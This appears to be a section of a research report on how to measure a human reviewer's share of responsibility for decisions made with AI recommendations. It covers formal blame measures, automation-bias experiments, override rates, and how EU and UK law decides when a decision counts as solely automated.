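In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start with an election among eleven voters. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory, whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5, yet each vote seems to matter more at 6–5. They define a vote's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change for the result to depend on that vote. At 6–5, k is 0 because any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result, so each has degree 1. At 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one vote could decide the election, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

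Suppose a lender has three reviewers vote on each refusal the AI recommends. How much of the decision is due to a given reviewer depends on the voting rule as well as the votes.

| Rule | Votes to refuse | k | Degree for each reviewer who voted to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| One vote is enough | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |

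These numbers can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. Under the unanimity rule they add up to 3, because each of the three reviewers could have stopped the refusal on their own.

The degrees also don't depend on how each reviewer reached her vote. If the majority rule applies and all three reviewers copy the system's score, each still has degree 1/2, the same as if she had read the file. The score has degree 1, because a different score would have changed all three votes.

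Chockler and Halpern separately define a person's *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility she should have expected her act to have, given her beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought that all ten were equally likely to have it, each has degree of blame 1/10. A court might instead use the beliefs a person ought to have had. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing its side effects has no blame given his own beliefs, but a high degree of blame if he should have looked up the side effects.

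### Dividing one refusal between two parties

A lender may want shares that add up, for instance to divide compensation. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide blame. They first calculate how much less likely each possible group could have made the outcome by acting together, and reduce that amount if acting would have been burdensome. A person's share is the amount she adds to a group's total when she joins it, averaged over every order in which people could join.

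With only two parties, the reviewer and the team that runs the scoring system, the formula is short. Let b be the blame of a group, from 0 to 1:

reviewer's share = ½ × b(reviewer) + ½ × [b(both) − b(system team)]

In a gate, either party alone could have prevented the refusal, so b is 1 for each of them and for both together. The reviewer's share is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. If the system and the reviewer each found fraud, and either finding was enough for a refusal, neither could have prevented it alone, but both together could. Her share is then ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0), which is also ½. The Shapley value is therefore the same for a reviewer whose approval was essential and one whose finding was redundant.

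The reviewer's share does depend on the pressure she is under. If her manager punishes overrides, she would have been penalized for rejecting the refusal at the gate. If this lowers b(reviewer) to 0.8, her share falls to 0.4 and the system team's rises to 0.6.

A person can be partly to blame for an outcome she voted against. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everyone thinks should pass. A member who voted no has a degree of blame of about 0.073. A member with the same beliefs and costs who voted yes still has about 0.022, because she could have helped pressure her colleagues.

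The Shapley value is the only division that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the whole group's blame, a person's share does not depend on their name, and anyone who contributes more to every group gets at least as large a share. The first is the doubtful one. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount in each. The gate's equation, D = S × H, is similar, since it makes little sense to ask how much of 1 × 1 comes from the second 1. The law does not always require shares either. When defendants are jointly and severally liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them.

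### What each party should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that a Shapley division can assign more blame to a party just for doing more of the work. They also want to judge an AI by what it should have recognised, as well as by its actual effects. They consider systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and sends uncertain ones to a person.

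For the process as a whole, blame is the increase in the chance of an error compared with leaving everything to humans:

blame = max(0, P(error with the AI) − P(error with humans alone))

They then reduce this number to account for any time or money the AI saves. For a single error, they ask whether a human working alone would have made it too, and whether the AI flagged the case for review. The last column gives the number of errors of each kind in their study of pneumonia diagnosis from chest X-rays.

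| Would a human alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for review? | Who is responsible? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the human | 2 |
| yes | no | the AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| no | yes or no | the AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

The simulated doctor was therefore responsible for 2 errors out of 158. A stronger neural network played the doctor and a weaker one played the AI. Two networks may share more mistakes than a network and a human doctor would, in which case the study overstates how many errors a human would have made without the AI. Using the AI also lowered the F1 score, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, from 0.896 to 0.831, and Qi and colleagues use this drop to measure the blame for introducing the AI.

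In the other case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. The combined grades had an agreement of 0.478 with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper gives the blame as 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This doesn't follow the paper's definition, which compares the process with human graders, not perfect agreement. Two human graders would also have disagreed with the reference grades sometimes, and the 0.522 includes that disagreement.

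Asking for a review would not have prevented the 83 errors in the second row of the table, so the failure to ask did not cause them. The AI and its designers are still responsible because the AI should have asked anyway, much as the sleeping reviewer neglected her duty even when the file supported refusal.

The framework adjusts less for what the *human* could know. She is responsible for a flagged error that she would have made alone, even if nobody could have spotted it. If she copies a wrong recommendation in a case she would have judged correctly alone, the error belongs in the third row, so under a literal reading of the definitions, the AI and the designers are responsible. A reviewer who approves every recommendation without checking it would then not be responsible for the mistakes that her review was supposed to catch.

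A later paper, *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), describes a more detailed way to trace influence, which breaks a joint project into requirements and tracks who shaped each one during a conversation. The findings suggest that AI has little influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions, which users don't always notice. The paper itself holds that no such trace can settle who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm.

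### What the score leaves uncertain

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures a person's contribution across many decisions by how uncertain the outcome is once we know everything the automated system did. Any remaining uncertainty must come from the human.

They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Let U(D) be the entropy of the lender's decision, and U(D | S) the average entropy that remains once we know the system's recommendation. In the loan example, where the recommendation is all we need to know about the system, the reviewer's responsibility is:

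U(D | S) / U(D)

Suppose the system recommends refusing half of all applicants. If the reviewer copies every recommendation, the lender refuses half, so U(D) is 1 bit. The recommendation fully determines the decision, so U(D | S) is 0 and her responsibility is 0/1 = 0. If she overrides one recommendation in ten, refusals and approvals equally often, U(D) is still 1 bit. U(D | S) is now −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9), or about 0.47 bits, so her responsibility is 47%.

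Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies possible targets, with a perfectly rational operator who knows how reliable the weapon is. If the operator and the designers have the same priorities, her responsibility falls as the weapon gets better at telling targets from other objects, and drops below 20% when the weapon's sensitivity is more than double hers. If their priorities differ greatly, she relies on the weapon less, and her responsibility rises. When the weapon is three times as sensitive as she is, this difference in priorities raises her responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

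A decision is due to the operator to the same degree under a gate as under a veto window, provided that she actually decides each case and we ignore timing, because in both designs she chooses between the same two outcomes on the same information. Baum and Laux treated the two designs as different in kind.

The formula can't be applied to one applicant's refusal, because a single event has no distribution from which to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two measures for that purpose. One compares the beliefs that a rational reviewer would form from all her information with the beliefs she would form from the system's information alone, and from her own alone:

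distance from system-only beliefs / (distance from system-only beliefs + distance from own-only beliefs)

If the score and the file would each have led the reviewer to the same beliefs, the two distances are equal and the result is ½. A careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate system therefore gets some credit. But the calculation assumes that she combined the evidence as well as possible, so the result is a benchmark and not evidence of what she did.

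The other measure, of how reasonable her action was, is e^(u − u*), where u is the expected value of what she did, given her information, and u* is the expected value of the best available action. The best action scores 1, and an action one unit worse scores about 0.37. But the score depends on what unit someone chooses. An action £1,000 worse than the best scores about 0.37 if the unit is £1,000, but about 0.00005 if it is £100.

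### The same reviewer, three numbers

The measures differ even in simple cases. The table compares a rubber-stamper at a gate with a reviewer who finds fraud that the system has also found, when either finding alone is enough. For Douer and Meyer's measure, the table assumes that the system and the reviewer each independently find fraud in one application in ten.

| Measure | Rubber-stamper at a gate | Reviewer who also finds fraud |
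|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Douer and Meyer | 0 | 0.60 |

The reviewer who rubber-stamped a refusal may have contributed more than the reviewer who found fraud, the same amount, or less, depending on the measure. Her contribution counts under Chockler and Halpern's measure because the refusal needed her click, but it is zero under Douer and Meyer's because her click was predictable.

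The degree of responsibility also depends on how we divide the process into variables. In the gate with a timeout, suppose a reviewer approves when her only alternative is silence. If the click and the timer have separate variables, her degree is 1, because holding the timer's variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change. If they share a variable, her degree is 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* has a similar example, in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the model allows the large voter to split his votes, the small voter has degree ½, because a 500–500 split would make her decisive.

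Shapley shares change with the number of parties. In a gate, the reviewer and the system team have ½ each. If we count the data supplier, the software vendor and the lender's credit department separately, and each could have stopped the refusal, the reviewer's share falls to ¼, although she did the same thing. A lender could therefore change its reviewer's share by splitting or merging departments.

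Douer and Meyer's measure would also be a poor target. A reviewer who ignored the file and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum, because her decisions would be independent of the recommendations. One who always did the opposite of the recommendation would score 0, like the copier, although she changed every decision. A careful reviewer would also score 0 if the system never erred. A lender that had to show a minimum score could reach it by telling reviewers to override some good recommendations at random. Douer and Meyer worry that people with little to contribute may interfere more than necessary and make the results worse.

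### Does causation come in degrees?

Some philosophers think these conflicts show that there is nothing to measure. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, imagines a dish of black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any other kind would have done, while no other herb could replace the small amount of cilantro. The beans are therefore closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro to being necessary. Sartorio thinks there is no principled way to decide which contributed more overall, and concludes that something either is a cause or is not. The two reviewers in the table differ in the same way, since the rubber-stamper's approval was necessary but not sufficient for the refusal, and the other reviewer's finding was sufficient but not necessary.

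Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, add that we don't need degrees of causation. If one person's act is "more of a cause" because it was more necessary, we can appeal directly to that necessity when we blame him more. Often we can also measure how much of an effect each person caused. Suppose a lender cuts a customer's credit limit by £2,500, and the system caused £2,000 of the cut and the reviewer £500. We can divide the cut this way without grading causation. A refused loan can't be divided, but we could still compare how negligent each party was.

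They also argue that no formula could combine necessity, sufficiency and the other dimensions into one overall ranking of causes. Their argument applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, treating each dimension as a voter that ranks the causes. When there are at least three causes, no method of combining the rankings can always produce a complete and consistent order, rank one cause above another whenever every dimension does, compare each pair of causes without regard to any others, and avoid letting a single dimension decide everything. The theorem doesn't rule out a ranking of just the system and the reviewer, but it applies once we add the software vendor or the reviewer's manager.

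Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that people do think of causation in degrees, and for good reason. In experiments about cooking contests that a team could win with one high score, participants rated a high scorer as less of a cause when teammates had also scored highly. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted such ratings closely. In one study that both papers discuss, some participants were completely confident that something was a *weak* cause. This counts against Baron and colleagues' suggestion that people who give middling ratings may just be unsure whether something is a cause. Illari and colleagues also point out that a patient with low blood sugar may have dozens of causes to consider, and needs to know which ones mattered most. Different measures can all help with that, just as scientists who score diet quality differently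 can agree that a diet is poor.

That is a good reason to keep several measures, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants a single threshold. Illari and colleagues accept that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility. People's ratings don't supply a threshold either, since the earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and Lagnado gave conflicting results on whether people hold an AI more or less responsible than a human. A rule requiring a "substantial human contribution" would have to specify what it measures, such as the reviewer's power to stop a refusal or the independence of her decisions from the score. These can differ, because a reviewer whose approval is required can stop any refusal even if she always follows the score.

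## How often do reviewers change what a system recommends, and what does that prove?

In 2026 the British data protection regulator published its findings on employers who use automated recruitment tools. Most of these employers believed that the tools only supported human decisions. Hiring managers were supposed to look at the candidates' scores and choose who would go through to the next stage. But the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

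The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but in practice she prioritises the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that she had rubber-stamped the rejections of the red candidates, and it treats those decisions as solely automated.

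A single override rate for this manager would be misleading. Suppose she sees 50 green candidates and 50 red ones, and the tool recommends interviewing the greens and rejecting the reds. If she rejects ten of the greens and all of the reds, she has overridden 10% of the tool's recommendations overall, but none of its recommendations to reject.

The ICO doesn't say how many managers behave like this. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research on organisations that have adopted AI, in which 84% said they check the AI's outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. But not all of these organisations use AI to make decisions about people, and a manager who glances at a red score before clicking "reject" could honestly say that she checks the output.

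Some organisations don't keep the records needed to calculate an override rate. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where analysts search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. For mid-salary jobs, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. The platform, the analysts or both may have caused the gap. The agency had no record of which profiles the platform had left out, or of why analysts kept or dropped the profiles it returned, so nobody can work out what the analysts contributed.

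### Accepting wrong recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. One way to measure it is to give reviewers some recommendations that the experimenter knows are wrong.

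The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real products may err less often, and the radiologists might have been warier if they hadn't first seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

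Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, makes mistakes by itself.

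Other experiments report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and creating one in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7%, which is 38 out of 560. This rate can't be compared with the mammogram results, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, where following the AI could not have created a new error.

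Reviewers who accept bad advice less often may still reject good advice just as often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Participants made an identification, received advice and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. But the cadets were about as reluctant as the public to switch when the advice was right.

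The design of the screen also affects how often reviewers override a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. A lender that asks reviewers for a written reason only when they override adds the same kind of effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also asking for a reason when reviewers agree with the system.

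### Biased recommendations

A reviewer who is supposed to protect people from discrimination must notice when the system discriminates. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, a participant read five CVs and picked three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the CVs for quality and signalled race through names and association memberships. Without AI, or with an AI that favoured neither group, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed the AI even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

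The experiment shows convincingly that the recommendations changed the choices, because the researchers decided which way each AI would lean. It is a weaker test of whether people would follow a biased AI against the evidence, because the candidates were about equally good and participants who followed the AI never had to reject a clearly better one.

Professionals with money at stake followed the AI far less. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking or human resources workers in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each pair, and their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they had chosen performed. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers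 told participants which kind they had.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they kept favouring the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred. But these frequent overrides didn't keep the discriminatory AI's bias out of the decisions. Participants without an AI favoured women over men, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men over women.

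Oversight can also reduce bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the candidates an AI recommended with the ones that recruiters then viewed, clicked on and contacted. On the paper's measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 by themselves and 0.791 after the recruiters chose among them. The recruiters scored slightly higher, 0.813, when they skipped the recommendations and searched by hand.

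### Judges who override and social workers who don't follow

Courts have the longest record of people disagreeing with algorithms. In experiments by Green and Chen in 2019, members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend or miss their court dates. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected predictions about black and white defendants differently. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this study and the research that followed.

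Later research on working judges, rather than volunteers, found that they often override the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than it would, which doesn't make her worse at predicting. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to see which would have led to fewer missed court dates and new arrests. They estimated what detained defendants would have done if released, relying on the court's almost random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

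By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have. But the two groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have told them apart by their override rates alone.

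Overrides can also do harm when reviewers apply them unevenly. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. The state had introduced its tool as a bail reform, but racial disparities grew and the number of releases did not rise.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the high override rates and small average effects that judges are not over-relying on these tools. That is probably right for the typical case, but a judge can override often and still defer when a case is close. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. She found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

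Doctors also override AI recommendations. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found override rates of 12% to 38% for AI alerts, although only four of the 50 studies it reviewed reported a rate. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors disregarded correct guidance in 16% of their decisions, so some overrides must be mistakes.

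The best evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of social workers had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each family. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that a child would end up in foster care. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families.

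The workers carried out about as many investigations as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The teams' notes suggest that the score freed them from searching through a family's history, so they paid more attention to what had changed. A manager who measured the tool's influence by how often workers followed the score might have concluded that they were ignoring it. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

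That result is unusual. Wilson and colleagues' *Humanwashing* cites a survey of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The social workers may have been able to add something because they had information that the algorithm lacked.

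### One override rate, two reviewers

A low override rate can suggest rubber-stamping, but it cannot by itself show whether reviewers deferred to the system or agreed with it. In the 2010s, Polish job centres used a computer system and a short questionnaire to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but almost never did, and critics used this against the system until Poland abandoned it in 2019. They had reason to suspect rubber-stamping, since it would be surprising if a short questionnaire were almost always right.

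A higher override rate is no easier to interpret. Suppose a lender's system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 40 of them. The first overrides only wrong recommendations, and the second chooses at random. Since one recommendation in 20 is wrong, about two of the second reviewer's overrides will correct an error, and the other 38 will replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision.

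| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every recommendation | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides only wrong recommendations | 4% | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Overrides at random | 4% | about 2 | about 38 | about 86 |

The two reviewers with the same override rate differ more from each other than either does from the reviewer who overrides nothing. If we know only that a reviewer overrode 40 recommendations, we can conclude only that she corrected between 0 and 40 errors.

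The override rate also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Some organisations use a rule that sends only doubtful outputs to a person. Yorke (*Beyond accuracy*, 2026) applied one such rule to eight versions of a system that sorted parliamentary questions by topic. All eight used the same AI model and were about equally accurate, but the share of outputs that the rule flagged for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. A reviewer who saw only the most doubtful 0.9% would probably override a larger share of them than if she saw 41%, even if she judged every case the same way.

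### Testing what the reviewer would have done

A careful reviewer differs from a rubber-stamper in what she would have done if the file had not supported the recommendation. The lender can test this by planting errors, slipping files with a known right answer and a wrong recommendation into the reviewer's queue. If it plants 20, the first reviewer in the table should catch about 16, since she catches 40 of 50 errors. The reviewer who overrides at random should catch about one.

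The lender also has to count overrides of correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 20 planted errors. It has to use invented or already settled files, so that no real applicant loses a loan because the reviewer missed an error. The result measures only how well the reviewer finds the kinds of error that the lender thought to plant.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring. A supplier may have built a system to satisfy one statistical definition of fairness, but EU courts have tended to judge discrimination by context. If a reviewer's assessment of whether a shortlist is fair differs from the system's, the lack of an agreed answer makes it hard to show that the system has biased her. Planting errors to test reviewers therefore works better for factual mistakes,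 such as a misread salary, than for contested judgements.

Another method is to record the reviewer's judgement before she sees the recommendation. The experiments with the pathologists and the cadets did this, and so did *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, which covered 1,300 assessments of ear images. Clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of them, and in 395 of those (79%) the clinician then accepted the AI's answer. The accepted answer was correct 379 times, so the high acceptance rate doesn't show that clinicians were rubber-stamping. They did much worse when they rejected the AI's answer, with a correct final diagnosis in only 33 of 104 cases.

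When a reviewer changes their mind after seeing a recommendation, the recommendation may not be the cause. In the ear study, clinicians changed 46 correct first diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer. In 33 of these cases, the AI had agreed with the first diagnosis, so the clinicians can't have been following the AI when they changed it. To separate the effect of the recommendation from ordinary second thoughts, researchers need a comparison group who reconsider without seeing a recommendation.

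Recording a first judgement also takes time, and a reviewer who knows that a score is coming may not try very hard. An easier check, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends, is to audit a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system. A second person who examines those files without seeing the score may find errors that the override rate cannot reveal, because nobody overrode them.

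The third method is to hide the recommendation at random, either from half of the reviewers or in half of the cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A risk assessment tool recommended either cash bail, where the arrested person must deposit money to be released, or release without payment. The researchers calculated a recommendation for all 1,891 cases but gave it to the judge in about half of them.

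The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge didn't. Most of the agreement therefore didn't come from deference, because it occurred even when the recommendation was hidden. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not make the decisions more accurate. Grimon and Mills point out that this trial evaluated only one judge, so another might have deferred much more, or not at all.

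### From a trial to a single case

The trial gives an average, but an arrested person wants to know whether the tool changed the decision about his own bail. Judea Pearl's "probability of necessity" expresses this but-for test as a probability. It is the chance that an effect would not have happened without a cause, given that both did happen. Here, it is the chance that a judge who saw a recommendation for cash bail and imposed it would not have done so if the recommendation had been hidden.

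In the trial, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge saw this in 335 cases. The judge imposed cash bail in 173 of them, or 52%. In another 344 cases the tool recommended cash bail but the judge didn't see the recommendation, and imposed it in 149, or 43%. At least two very different stories fit these numbers:

- The recommendation only ever pushed the judge towards cash bail. In every 100 cases, 43 people would have had to pay anyway, and the tool added about eight more. It was then necessary for 8 of the 52, or about 16%.
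- The recommendation reversed the judge's view every time cash bail was at stake. Seeing it put the judge off cash bail in the 43 cases where it would otherwise have been imposed, and led the judge to impose it in 52 different ones. The tool was then necessary for all 52.

The second story is far-fetched, but the trial can't rule it out, because the judge decided each case either with the recommendation or without it and never both ways. If p₁ is the rate of cash bail when the judge sees the recommendation, and p₀ is the rate when it is hidden, the probability of necessity lies between these limits:

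- lowest possible value: (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, or 0 if that is negative
- highest possible value: (1 − p₀) / p₁, or 1 if that is greater than 1

For cash bail, the limits are about 16% and 100%. If we count every case in which the judge agreed with the tool, including those where it recommended release, the limits are 7% and 40%. A larger trial would measure p₁ and p₀ more precisely but would leave a gap between the limits. To close it, we need an assumption, for example that seeing a recommendation never makes a judge less likely to follow it. That would rule out the second story and leave only the lower limit, about 16%.

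At 16%, the tool's recommendation made the difference for about one in six of the people who had to pay. Any of them who had to prove that it more likely than not changed his own case would therefore fail.

An override rate is weaker evidence still, because it gives us p₁ without p₀. Suppose we know only that reviewers refuse 95% of the loans that a system recommends refusing. Without the system, they might have refused the same people, as Ruth would have after reading the file, or none of them, like Nadia. The probability that the score was necessary could be anything from 0 to 1.

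The lender can narrow this range for a particular case if the reviewer wrote down a decision before seeing the score, or if the notes mention information the system didn't have. Neither kind of evidence requires a large trial, but the lender has to collect it at the time of the decision.

### Setting a target for overrides

A regulator who suspects rubber-stamping might require reviewers to override a minimum share of recommendations. Reviewers could meet that requirement by overriding at random, just as they could meet a minimum score on Douer and Meyer's measure. The random reviewer in the table would meet a 4% minimum, even though the lender ends up with more wrong decisions with her than without her.

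The 4% target would also do more damage as the system improved. Suppose the lender reduces wrong recommendations from 50 in 1,000 to 10. A perfect reviewer would then override 1% of all recommendations. To reach 4%, she would also have to reverse 30 that she knew were right.

Pressure can change how often people override a system's recommendations without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon after. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

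Reviewers would find it harder to meet a minimum catch rate for planted errors by making pointless overrides. A reviewer who reversed 4% of recommendations at random would catch only about 4% of the planted errors. To catch half of them, she would have to reverse half of all the recommendations she reviewed.

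## When do European and British authorities call a decision "solely automated"?

Europe's main rule about automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this idea back to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

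Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A lender that refuses loans automatically therefore needs one of these justifications and usually has to offer safeguards, but it needs neither if a reviewer's click takes the refusals outside Article 22.

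For a decision not to count as "solely automated", European regulators' 2017 guidelines, as quoted by Rijo, require human involvement that is "not a token review". The regulators therefore rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which a reviewer's click would be enough in a gate because every refusal needs it. The click passes the but-for test, but the reviewer has to contribute something more. The guidelines' phrase doesn't settle what that is, and courts and regulators have since used several different tests.

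### A credit score as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its partners, and that they made the decisions.

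The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether the score could itself be the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), held that it could, if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court went through the three conditions in Article 22:

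- There must be a decision. The Court thought this concept broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

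The bank's employees play almost no part in this reasoning. Once the score is the decision, there is no need to ask whether an employee's approval was meaningful, because the score exists before she opens the file. What employees usually do matters only under the third condition, as evidence of how much the score affects applicants. In terms of the loan example, the Court found no human in the step that produces S, then considered how closely D follows S.

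That is a claim about type causation. The Court relied on what usually happens to people with low scores, and made no finding about who had read OQ's application or what they thought of it.

The Court had good reasons to look at the pattern. If only the lender's act could be a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give applicants the extra information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, and the lender generally would not have that information to give. The Court also thought that treating the score as mere preparation would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. And SCHUFA needs to know its duties when it calculates a score, which would be impossible if they depended on how carefully a bank employee later read the file.

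But "in almost all cases" is weak evidence of causation on its own, because reviewers like Ruth might have refused the same applicants without seeing any scores. The Court didn't have to consider this possibility, because the Wiesbaden court had already stated in its question that the lender draws strongly on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on this description to decide whether a score was a decision. If a lender disputed the description, somebody would have to show how the lender treats similar applicants when its reviewers can't see a score.

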